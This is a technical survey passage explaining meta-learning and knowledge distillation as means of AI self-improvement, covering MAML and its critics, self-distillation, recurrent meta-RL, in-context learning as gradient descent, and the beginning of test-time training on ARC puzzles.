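# Meta-learning and knowledge distillation as means of AI self-improvement

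## What it means for a system to improve how it learns

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system uses its experience of many tasks to get better at learning new ones. Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers developed meta-learning to reduce the amount of data a new task needs, and distillation to compress a large, slow model into a small, fast one. Both have since become ways for an AI system to take part in its own training. Meta-learning can produce a training rule that no person wrote, and in self-distillation the teacher is the student itself, or a copy or earlier generation of it.

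Meta-learning is an older idea than distillation. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He built a small self-extending language to try this out, but conceded that its results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were too weak. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991) took a narrower approach in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They wrote the rule that adjusts the connections between neurons as a function with its own parameters, then proposed finding good parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. *Learning to Learn* (Thrun and Pratt, 1998) gave the field an overview and much of its vocabulary. Distillation has a separate origin in *Model Compression*,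 in which Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) used a large collection of models to label data and trained a single small neural network on those labels.

### How a model learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. For a classifier looking at a photograph of a cat, the loss is low if the classifier gives "cat" a high probability. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight the other way:

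$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a model with a single weight and a loss of $(\theta - 3)^2$ might start at $\theta = 0$, where the loss is 9 and the gradient is $-6$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times on billions of weights.

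Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, so practitioners often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it: $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. An update that small is easy to store, try out and discard, which helps a system that has to test many candidate changes to itself.

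Reinforcement learning handles tasks that have no right answers to copy. It uses a policy, the model's rule for turning observations into probabilities over actions, and a reward, a number that scores the result. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The policy receives the picture of the track and the car's speed, and picks a direction, a speed and whether to brake. The reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. A discount factor below 1 shrinks rewards that arrive late. At 0.99 per step, a finish after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and a finish after 200 steps is worth 0.13, so training favours driving fast. Broadly, training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than usual. A language model is also a policy. It observes the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.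 Its reward can come from any verifier, meaning anything that distinguishes good outputs from bad, such as the rules of a game, a suite of software tests or a grader.

In ordinary training, people choose the starting weights, the loss, the update rule and the training data in advance. Together these make up the learning procedure, which turns experience into changes in a model. Training changes the model's weights but leaves the procedure fixed.

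### The two loops of meta-learning

Suppose there are photographs of many kinds of animal but only ten of each, too few to train a decent classifier from scratch for any one pair. But Hoppmann and Scholz point out that telling cats from dogs takes much the same skills as telling cats from horses: finding the animal in the picture, recognising noses and ears, and taking in the silhouette. So each pair of animals can serve as a small task, and a model can train across these tasks.

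An inner loop learns a single task from its few images. An outer loop then checks how well the inner loop did, using images of the same animals that it had held back, and adjusts the learning procedure accordingly. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the difference, the inner loop works over the examples of one task and the outer loop over the set of tasks. Writing $\omega$ for the adjustable part of the learning procedure, the outer loop solves

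$$\min_{\omega} \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)} \left[ L_T^{\text{test}}\big(\theta_T(\omega)\big) \right], \qquad \theta_T(\omega) = \text{Learn}\big(\omega, D_T^{\text{train}}\big)$$

The right-hand part is the inner loop, which runs the procedure $\omega$ on the training examples $D_T^{\text{train}}$ of a task $T$ to get weights $\theta_T$. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which chooses $\omega$ to minimize the average loss of those weights on fresh examples across the distribution of tasks $p(T)$. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) stress in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that the inner loop uses $\omega$ but cannot change it. The system is finally tested on tasks that played no part in training, such as pairs of animals it has never seen. Learning such a task from a handful of examples is called few-shot adaptation.

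In the one-weight model, suppose each task has its own target $c$, either 2 or 4, with loss $(\theta - c)^2$, and the inner loop takes one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.1. A task this simple needs no separate test data. From a starting weight of 0, the average loss after that step is 6.4. From a starting weight of 3, midway between the targets, it is 0.64. An outer loop that can change only the starting weight will therefore settle on 3. If it can change only the learning rate, it will settle on 0.5, because a single step at that rate lands exactly on the target from any starting weight.

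The learned starting weight and the learned rate carry over to new tasks differently. On a new task with its target at $-10$, the learned starting weight makes the result worse, with a loss of 108 after one step compared with 64 from a start at 0. The learned rate still solves the task, but it also depends on what the training tasks had in common. On a steeper loss, $3(\theta - c)^2$, the same rate overshoots and makes the loss four times as large. Hospedales and colleagues call the general problem meta-overfitting, where what the outer loop learned on its training tasks fails to carry over to new ones, and they report that it is fairly common when there are few training tasks.

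To improve $\omega$ step by step, the outer loop can use a meta-gradient, the derivative of performance after learning with respect to the parameters of the learning procedure. In the toy case, this derivative takes only simple algebra. In a real network, it requires differentiating through every step the inner loop took, which takes a lot of computation, and some researchers use evolutionary search instead. The inner loop need not use gradient descent. Hospedales and colleagues describe a network that reads a whole training set and outputs the weights of a predictor in a single pass. The slow optimisation happens earlier, in the outer loop.

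Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning also makes new tasks easier to learn, but Hospedales and colleagues distinguish it from meta-learning by its objective. Pretraining optimizes performance on the first task, and any help with later tasks is a by-product. In meta-learning, the outer loop scores a candidate procedure by how much it helps with later learning.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

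Distillation needs a measure of how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. Both models produce probability distributions, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that, for one photograph, the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "lynx" and 0.1 to "dog", while the student assigns 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the divergence from teacher to student is 0.099. Swapping the two gives 0.117, so the divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on direction. With the teacher as $P$, the penalty is large if the student assigns almost no probability to an output that is likely under the teacher's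 distribution. With the student as $P$, it is large if the student assigns high probability to outputs that are very unlikely under the teacher's.

Distillation adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make the divergence small over many inputs $x$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Ordinary classification is the special case in which the "teacher" is a label that puts all its probability on one answer. The sum then reduces to $-\log p_\theta(\text{cat} \mid x)$, the standard classification loss. A teacher model's probability of 0.2 for "lynx" also indicates that this cat looks somewhat like a lynx, which the label leaves out. Engineers can increase such small probabilities with a setting called temperature.

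Meta-learning changes the learning procedure directly, whereas distillation changes the student's weights. Distilling a large model into one that fits on a phone is useful, but it doesn't improve how either model learns. Distillation counts as improving learning when the teacher supplies better targets than the student could otherwise have had, since targets are part of what the student learns from. It also counts when the student becomes a better learner or teacher for the next round. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Noisy Student, an image-classification method in which a teacher labels unlabelled pictures and the student trained on them becomes the next teacher. Each round helps the next through the data it produces, but the procedure for labelling, filtering and training stays the same.

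Meta-learning and distillation belong in one discussion because both feed the results of earlier learning into later learning. Meta-learning does this by improving the learning procedure, and distillation by providing targets for training successor models. The two can also work in the same system. Hoppmann and Scholz count distillation among the techniques behind DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large generalist agent built on meta-learning.

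### Performing better, changing the procedure, learning better

"Self-improvement" can refer to several things, and a lot of confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another. Suppose a woman learning Spanish vocabulary goes through a whole deck of flashcards every evening, and after a month she knows 400 words instead of 100. She performs better, but she studies exactly as she did on the first evening.

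Then she changes her learning procedure. She now puts a card away for a week if she gets it right and sees it again the next day if she misses it. The new routine may be worse than the old one, for example if she is poor at judging which words she really knows. The change produces an improver gain, meaning that it makes later learning better, only if she learns more words in the same time than she would have with the old routine.

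Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, make the same separation for robots, and write it as two updates:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The learner $x$, which includes the robot's policy, changes with experience $D$ under the current learning procedure $\varphi$. A revision process $R$ can also change the procedure itself. In ordinary training, the procedure stays fixed at every step ($\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t$), however good $x$ becomes.

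Which side of this divide a component falls on depends on its use. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, illustrate the point with a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software. An instruction to run the tests before submitting a patch changes how the agent does its job. A rule for choosing which corrected attempts go into the training data changes how later versions of the agent learn. Both might be a few lines of text in a prompt. Pu and colleagues add that standard meta-learning leaves $R$ alone, so the outer loop keeps whatever form its designers gave it. (Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, a theoretical program that could rewrite every part of itself, is the exception on paper.)

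An improver gain is much harder to establish than better performance. Suppose the woman learned 300 words in her first month and 400 in her second, after she changed her routine. The increase could have come from the Spanish she already knew by then, since new words are easier to learn when she can see how they relate to old ones. To test the new routine, she would need a twin with the same vocabulary and the same free hours who had kept to the old one. That is impossible for a person, but engineers can copy a model's starting weights, run the old procedure on one copy and the new procedure on the other, and compare the results, though this is expensive. Han and colleagues call for this kind of comparison, with shared starting learners, matched resources and independent tests. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, a new procedure $P'$ beats an old one $P$ if $J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$, where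 $L_0$ is the common starting learner and $J$ scores the resulting learner.

Starting weights fit awkwardly into this scheme, and the surveys disagree about them. Pu and colleagues count a model's initialisation among the choices that govern how it learns, along with the training objective and the rules for selecting data. Luo and colleagues treat a learned starting point as something the system has acquired, more like already knowing Italian when Spanish lessons begin. They say it benefits later learning but do not call it an improved procedure. The broader usage seems reasonable, given that an outer loop can optimise a starting point just as it optimises a learning rate. But an experiment cannot then hold the starting learner fixed, because the starting weights are what changed. It can only compare learning from one start with learning from another, under the same update rule and with the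 same data.

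## MAML: learning a starting point for fast adaptation

In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, the outer loop adjusts only the weights from which each inner loop starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called it model-agnostic because it works with any model that learns by gradient descent, including models that classify images, fit curves or control a robot. Earlier methods had trained a separate update rule or needed a special kind of network. MAML adds no parameters, and the model adapts to a new task by taking a few ordinary gradient steps from the learned starting weights.

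### One round of training

Each round of the outer loop begins by drawing a small batch of tasks. For each task $i$, the program takes the current starting weights $\theta$, computes the loss on a few training examples and makes one gradient step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The program then measures the loss of the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on fresh examples from the same task. Without fresh examples, the outer loop would favour starting points from which a network can quickly memorise five photographs. Finally, the program adds up these losses across tasks, changes $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the sum, and discards the adapted weights.

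To find that direction, the program needs the meta-gradient. The start $\theta$ affects the final loss only through $\theta_i'$, so the chain rule gives the derivative of $\theta_i'$ with respect to $\theta$, multiplied by the gradient at $\theta_i'$. Differentiating the gradient step brings in a second derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta \, L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha H_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i'), \qquad H_i(\theta) = \nabla^2 L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

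Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_i$ is the Hessian, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights change. The bracketed term describes how much of a small shift in the starting weights remains after the inner step. Where the loss curves sharply, the step undoes most of the shift.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The program never builds this matrix, because an additional backward pass through the network gives its product with a vector. Even so, the computation grows with the length of the inner loop. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write the meta-gradient for several steps as a product with one factor containing a Hessian per step, and conclude that MAML suits tasks that need only a few steps. First-order MAML avoids this computation by replacing each of these factors with the identity.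 It still computes the gradient at the adapted weights, but applies it to the starting weights as if the inner steps had only added a constant.

### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose two tasks share a single weight $\theta$. Task A has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and is solved at 0. Task B has loss $\tfrac{3}{2}(\theta-4)^2$ and is solved at 4. B's loss curves three times as sharply, so its gradient is larger at the same distance from the solution. One gradient step with step size 0.25 covers three quarters of the distance to the solution in B, but only one quarter in A.

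Ordinary training on the summed loss sets $\theta + 3(\theta - 4)$ to zero, which puts the start at 3. MAML minimizes the sum after the step instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75\,\theta)^2 + \tfrac{3}{2}\big(0.25\,(\theta-4)\big)^2$$

Its minimum is at $\theta = 1$. First-order MAML settles in between.

| Training method | Start | Weight on A : weight on B | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
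|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1 : 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 1 : 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 3 : 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

Of the three starting points, MAML's gives the best result after one step of adaptation, though it is by far the worst without any. One step nearly solves B from anywhere nearby, so starting farther from 4 does little harm, but it makes slow progress on A, so the start must already be close to 0.

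The third column shows how strongly each task's solution pulls on the start. For a task with curvature $h$, the pull is $h$ in ordinary training, $h(1-\alpha h)$ in first-order MAML and $h(1-\alpha h)^2$ in MAML. One factor of $(1-\alpha h)$ comes from measuring the loss after the step, and the other from differentiating through that step. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) derives the same weighting for linear regression with many weights, if each task has plenty of data for its step. If both tasks had equal curvature, MAML and ordinary training would give the same start, as they would for the earlier tasks with targets at 2 and 4.

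First-order MAML stays at 2 no matter how long it trains. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this kind of bias as irreducible. Nichol and colleagues proposed an even simpler method, Reptile, which trains on a task for several steps and then moves the starting point partway towards the resulting weights. With one inner step, Reptile is the same as ordinary training and would settle at 3.

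### The few-shot tests of 2017

An N-way K-shot test measures how well a classifier adapts to new classes from a few examples. The tester picks N classes absent from training, gives the learner K labelled examples of each, and has it classify new images from those classes. In a 5-way 1-shot test, the learner gets five labelled images in total, and guessing would score 20 percent. The tester repeats this for many random choices of classes and averages the accuracy.

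Finn and colleagues tested MAML on two image collections. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. MiniImagenet contains photographs from 100 classes, 64 for training and 36 for validation and testing. On Omniglot, MAML reached 95.8 percent in the 20-way 1-shot test, two points above the earlier matching networks method, and scores on the 5-way tests were close to the maximum. On MiniImagenet, which was harder, MAML with a small network of four convolutional layers scored 48.7 percent from one example per class and 63.1 percent from five. The best earlier scores in the comparison were 43.6 and 60.6 percent.

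The first-order version came within one point of full MAML on MiniImagenet and sped up computation by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that it loses little accuracy because networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often near zero. Nichol and colleagues give a complementary explanation. For small steps, the meta-gradient includes a term that aligns the gradients from different examples of one task, so that a step on some examples also helps on the rest. With a single inner step, this term is half as large in the first-order version as in full MAML.

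Finn and colleagues also tested MAML on conflicting tasks. In one experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase. After one gradient step on five points, MAML's mean squared error was 0.67, compared with 2.41 for a network trained on all the waves together. The waves have different outputs for the same input, so joint training teaches a network little more than their average. In another experiment, a simulated cheetah had to run either forwards or backwards. MAML's policy had an average return of about −51 before adapting, when it had no information about which way to run, and 293 after one gradient step.

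Prototypical Networks, which Snell, Swersky and Zemel also introduced in 2017, adapt without gradient steps. A trained network turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and the method averages the vectors of the K examples in each class to get a prototype. It then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. The outer loop still trains the embedding on many small tasks, but the inner loop only computes averages. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the method's accuracy on MiniImagenet as 49.4 and 68.2 percent, slightly above MAML's, though with a wider network and additional training classes. The approach has no obvious equivalent for the cheetah, which has no labelled classes to average.

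### Rapid learning or feature reuse

Han and colleagues treat MAML as a boundary case of self-improvement, and want evidence for a learned starting point kept in a separate category from evidence for a learned update rule. Finn and colleagues note that the outer loop could also learn the step size. There is also some doubt about what the learned starting point contributes.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu et al., 2019) sets out two possibilities. The learned starting point might let a few steps make large, useful changes in all the network's layers, which the paper calls rapid learning. Or the network might already compute features that suit every task, so that the inner loop barely needs to change them, which the paper calls feature reuse. The last layer, or head, has to change in either case, because its first output might stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the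 next. The two possibilities differ in how much the other layers, called the body, change.

"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" trained networks with MAML on MiniImagenet, then froze every layer except the last, called the head, during testing. Accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.3 percent with one example per class, and from 63.1 to 61.0 percent with five. The paper also let all layers adapt and compared each layer's output before and after on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The head scored below 0.5, and the other layers scored above 0.9.

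Next they removed the body's inner loop from training as well. This variant, ANIL (almost no inner loop), scored 46.7 and 61.5 percent, and each training step ran 1.7 times as fast. They also discarded the head at test time and classified images by how similar their features were to those of the labelled examples, which required no gradient steps and scored 48.0 and 62.2 percent.

On these benchmarks, then, most of what looks like fast learning happened in the outer loop, before the new task arrived. But adapting the body does seem to help a little when there are more examples to learn from, since the drop of two points with five examples per class is larger than the run-to-run variation. Raghu and colleagues also acknowledge that they mainly used standard benchmarks. In MiniImagenet, the new classes come from the same collection of photographs as the old ones, which makes it easy to reuse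 features.

In one of their comparisons, training with two loops still produced better features. When features were tested without a head and with one example per class, those from MAML scored 48.4 percent, while those from the same small network trained as an ordinary classifier on all the training classes scored 39.7 percent. If that held generally, meta-learning would be worth using to find features, even if the network learned little about how to learn.

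### An ordinary classifier as the rival

Tian and colleagues found otherwise. They merged all the small training tasks into one large classification problem and trained a network on it in the usual way, with no inner loop. Then they removed the last layer and froze the rest. For each new task, they fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of its few examples.

They also added self-distillation, training a second network with the same architecture on the same images. Its loss gave equal weight to the true labels and to the KL divergence from the first network's predictions. Tian and colleagues suggest that this improves accuracy because the teacher's probabilities show which classes are similar, as in the earlier example of the cat and the lynx. The second network could then teach a third. Accuracy generally rose for two or three generations and then started to fall, unless the embeddings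 were rescaled to equal length.

| Method | Network | MiniImagenet, 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline from 2017 | small convolutional network | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| MAML | 4 layers, 32 filters each | 48.7% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary embedding | 4 layers, 64 filters each | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| MetaOptNet, a later meta-learner | 12-layer residual network | 62.6% | 78.6% |
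| Ordinary embedding | 12-layer residual network | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary embedding with self-distillation | 12-layer residual network | 64.8% | 82.1% |

Much of the gap between MAML and the bottom row of the table comes from the larger, newer network used in that row, and even in the four-layer comparison, the ordinary embedding has twice as many filters. The fairest comparison in the table is with MetaOptNet, which the ordinary embedding roughly matched and the distilled one beat. The 2017 fine-tuning baseline also looks much too weak in hindsight, so MAML's original lead over it is weak evidence that MAML beats pretraining done well. On Meta-Dataset, a more varied benchmark, the ordinary embedding beat the best previous result on nine of ten image collections, all except aircraft.

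Tian and colleagues offer a reason for its success. The classes in these benchmarks never conflict, so many small problems combine into one harder problem, and features that solve the hard problem also serve the small ones. Sine waves and running directions cannot be merged in this way, and Tian and colleagues accept that MAML may still be the better choice in reinforcement learning. But ANIL, which adapts only the head, matched MAML on two simulated control problems and did much better on a third, the cheetah's choice of direction, with an average return of 363 compared with 170. For contradictory tasks the outer loop still seems worth having, but the case for adapting the whole network is weaker. (Choosing a direction may not require much from the lower layers.)

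### Replies on behalf of MAML

One reply is that feature reuse is only a tendency of MAML, and possibly a harmful one. Oh and colleagues (2020) reversed ANIL in a method called BOIL, which freezes the head during the inner loop so that the body has to change for each task. Collins and colleagues report that this did not hurt performance. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different domain than the training images, and infers that reuse may be the weaker strategy for such tasks. This fits the suspicion that the standard benchmarks made reuse look better than it is.

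Collins and colleagues make a different argument, which the one-weight example already illustrates. That model has no features to reuse, yet MAML's start still cuts the loss after one step by more than half. In linear regression with fast-adapting and slow-adapting tasks, they show that the advantage depends on how the solutions are arranged. Compare each start's average loss after one step with the best loss attainable on each task, and call the difference the excess. Under their conditions,

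$$\frac{\text{excess of ordinary training}}{\text{excess of MAML}} \approx 1 + \frac{R^2}{r_H}$$

where $R$ is the distance between the centre of the slow tasks' solutions and the centre of the fast tasks' solutions, and $r_H$ measures how widely the slow tasks' solutions are scattered. MAML gains most when the slow tasks resemble one another and differ from the fast ones, because a single start can then be close to all the slow tasks at once. If the slow tasks are widely scattered, no start is close to all of them, and the additional computation buys little. Collins and colleagues report experiments with neural networks that support the same pattern.

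*Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the pretraining claim. It compares pretraining with MAML on 21 few-shot benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimizer for both and training every model to convergence. It measures the gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across test tasks. Statisticians usually count 0.2 as small. Pretraining was ahead by 0.09 on average when a benchmark's tasks were similar to one another, and MAML was ahead by about 0.1 when they were diverse.

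Those averages hide large leads for each method on individual datasets. With the full meta-gradient and five inner steps, pretraining led by 1.24 on a texture dataset, while MAML led by 1.04 on a bird dataset. Both datasets are classed as low in diversity, so diversity alone cannot explain which method does better. On MiniImagenet, pretraining led by 0.2 when MAML took five steps at test time, and MAML led by 0.13 when it took ten. These results undermine the idea that pretraining always wins, but a near-tie still favours pretraining because it takes less compute to train.

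Miranda and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two methods with GPT-2, a language model, on a collection of web text. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than its successors, which can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any gradient steps.

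## Language models adapting from a few examples

A network can learn a new task while its weights stay frozen. MAML's inner loop adapts to a task by changing the weights, but a network can also adapt through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes its input. If the activations carry information forward, the network's response to the tenth input can depend on the first nine.

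### Recurrent agents that learn with fixed weights

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of activations that it updates at every step and feeds back into itself. In 2016, two groups used such networks for reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues called their method RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described a nearly identical one in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. At each step, the agent receives the current observation, its last action and the resulting reward, so the hidden state can record which actions led to reward. The agent plays each task for several episodes, and the hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new task begins.

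The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning. It adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all the episodes of a task. Han and colleagues describe the result as a fast learning algorithm that is stored in the recurrent weights and adapts through changes in the hidden state.

Because the total counts, an early sacrifice can be worthwhile. In one of Wang's experiments, the agent had five pulls on a row of eleven slot machines. One of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but its payout identified the good machine (0.2 meant machine 2, for example). The trained agent pulled the eleventh machine once and then the good one four times, for a total of about 20, compared with 5 for five pulls on a poor machine. Standard algorithms for slot-machine problems would not find this strategy, since they treat a machine's payout as information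 about that machine alone. The outer loop had built a learning procedure for this family of tasks.

On ordinary slot-machine problems, Duan and colleagues found that RL² roughly matched the algorithms mathematicians had designed for them, but fell behind the best one with 50 machines and 500 pulls. A network of the same design closed that gap when they trained it to imitate the best algorithm, so the hidden state could evidently support a better inner loop than the outer loop had produced.

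### In-context learning in GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported something similar for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 is a transformer, so each new token can draw on the activations of all the earlier tokens in the prompt instead of a recurrent hidden state. A user who wants a word translated can put a few translated words in front of it, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 got 34 percent of answers right with no worked examples in the prompt, 66 percent with one, and 80 percent with a larger set of examples.

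GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in ordinary text, without a purpose-built outer loop over small tasks. Brown and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction served as the outer loop because text is full of small tasks. For example, a page may contain a list of sums or a column of names and dates, and after the first few entries the rest become easier to predict.

Pretraining on long documents rewards a language model for learning within a document, even though nobody chose the documents for that purpose. When a document contains a list, for example, the loss on the last entry is measured after the model has had the chance to learn from the earlier ones. The outer loop in meta-learning measures the same kind of loss. Next-token prediction shares this feature with meta-learning, although it looks like plain pretraining by the distinction that Hospedales and colleagues draw.

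Brown and colleagues were unsure how much GPT-3 learned from a prompt. It might learn a new task from the examples, or it might recognise a task from its training, in which case the examples would only indicate which task to do. They expected this to vary by task.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) gives the most precise account of how a frozen network could learn from examples. It proves that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

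An attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of the other tokens, multiplies each token's value by the strength of its match, and adds up the results. Ordinary attention converts the match strengths into positive numbers that sum to 1 before multiplying. Linear attention, a simplified version, skips this conversion.

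Suppose the prompt contains two input-output pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict the output for the input 3. A one-weight model $y = wx$ starts at $w = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, and its loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient at $w = 0$ is $-(1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = -10$. One gradient descent step moves the weight to 1, and the prediction for 3 is then 3.

Now let a linear attention layer use the inputs as keys, the outputs as values, and 3 as the query. The query matches the two keys with strengths $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. The weighted sum of the values is $3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4 = 30$. The layer's output matrix multiplies this by 0.1, which again gives 3.0. The two results agree because both procedures multiply the same numbers in a different order:

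$$\Big(\eta \sum_j y_j x_j\Big)\, x_{\text{query}} \;=\; \eta \sum_j y_j \,\big(x_j \, x_{\text{query}}\big)$$

On the left, gradient descent first builds a new weight and then applies it to the query. On the right, attention compares the query with each example and never forms the new weight at all. (If the starting weight is not 0, the values hold the errors of the starting prediction instead of the raw outputs.)

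The true answer is 6, since both examples fit $y = 2x$, so one step gets only halfway there. More layers can get closer. In von Oswald's construction, the layer also updates the example tokens by subtracting from each output the part that the new weight predicts. This leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer of the same kind adds $0.1 \times (3 \times 1 + 6 \times 2) = 1.5$, for a prediction of 4.5, and a third reaches 5.25. These predictions are exactly the same as those from two and three ordinary gradient steps.

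The step size is stored in the layer's frozen weights, so the outer loop can tune it, like the learning rate in the earlier one-weight example. It has the same weakness, because a step size of 0.2 would solve this task in one step but overshoot on examples with larger inputs.

A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, and the trained layers behaved almost exactly like the constructed one. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that when the inputs to such problems are drawn from a standard normal distribution, no choice of weights for a single linear attention layer does better on average than one gradient step.

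### Whether large models do this

Large language models differ from these layers in almost every way. They use ordinary attention, stack it in dozens of layers with other computations in between, and are trained on text.

Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that the gradient-descent account still applies. They found similar changes inside a GPT-style model when it read examples in a prompt and when it was fine-tuned on the same examples. But when Deutch and colleagues revisited the comparison later that year, they found that untrained networks with random weights got similar scores on such measures. Untrained networks cannot learn from a prompt, so the similarity is poor evidence that trained networks do so by gradient descent.

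Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised a different problem. A gradient step on a set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference, whereas a real language model's answers can change with the order of the examples in the prompt. This counts against the simplest version of the account, but less against looser versions, because gradient steps on one example at a time would also depend on order.

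An older doubt is whether the examples teach the model anything. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) replaced the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. It should have fallen much further if the model was fitting a rule to those labels. Apparently the examples mostly conveyed the topic, the format and the list of possible answers. Labels seem to matter more for larger models, however. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) swapped the labels, so that "positive" stood for negative reviews and vice versa. Small models largely ignored the swap, but the largest ones often followed it, even though it contradicted what they had learned about those words in training.

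Large models can learn a mapping from the prompt even when it contradicts their pretraining. Whether they do so by anything like gradient descent remains open. The gradient descent account is proven for one linear layer, and it also describes small transformers trained on regression problems well. For language models, I would treat it as showing what frozen weights can do, but there is little evidence that these models actually do it.

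### Test-time training on ARC puzzles

Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on the examples of one task, then discards the update after the model answers. The best-known results come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or remove everything except the largest shape. The solver has to apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule and typically two to six demonstrations, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

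In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) developed a full method for test-time training. They began with a language model that they had already fine-tuned on ARC-like puzzles. A puzzle with three demonstrations has far too few to train on directly, so they made three "leave-one-out" tasks from it. In each task, they hid the answer to a different demonstration and kept the other two as examples.

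Next they made more tasks by transforming the grids. A puzzle usually still makes sense after it is rotated or mirrored, or after its colours are swapped. Four rotations, each with and without a mirror image, would turn the three tasks into 24, and swapping colours adds many more. The program then trained a separate small LoRA update for each puzzle, using these tasks.

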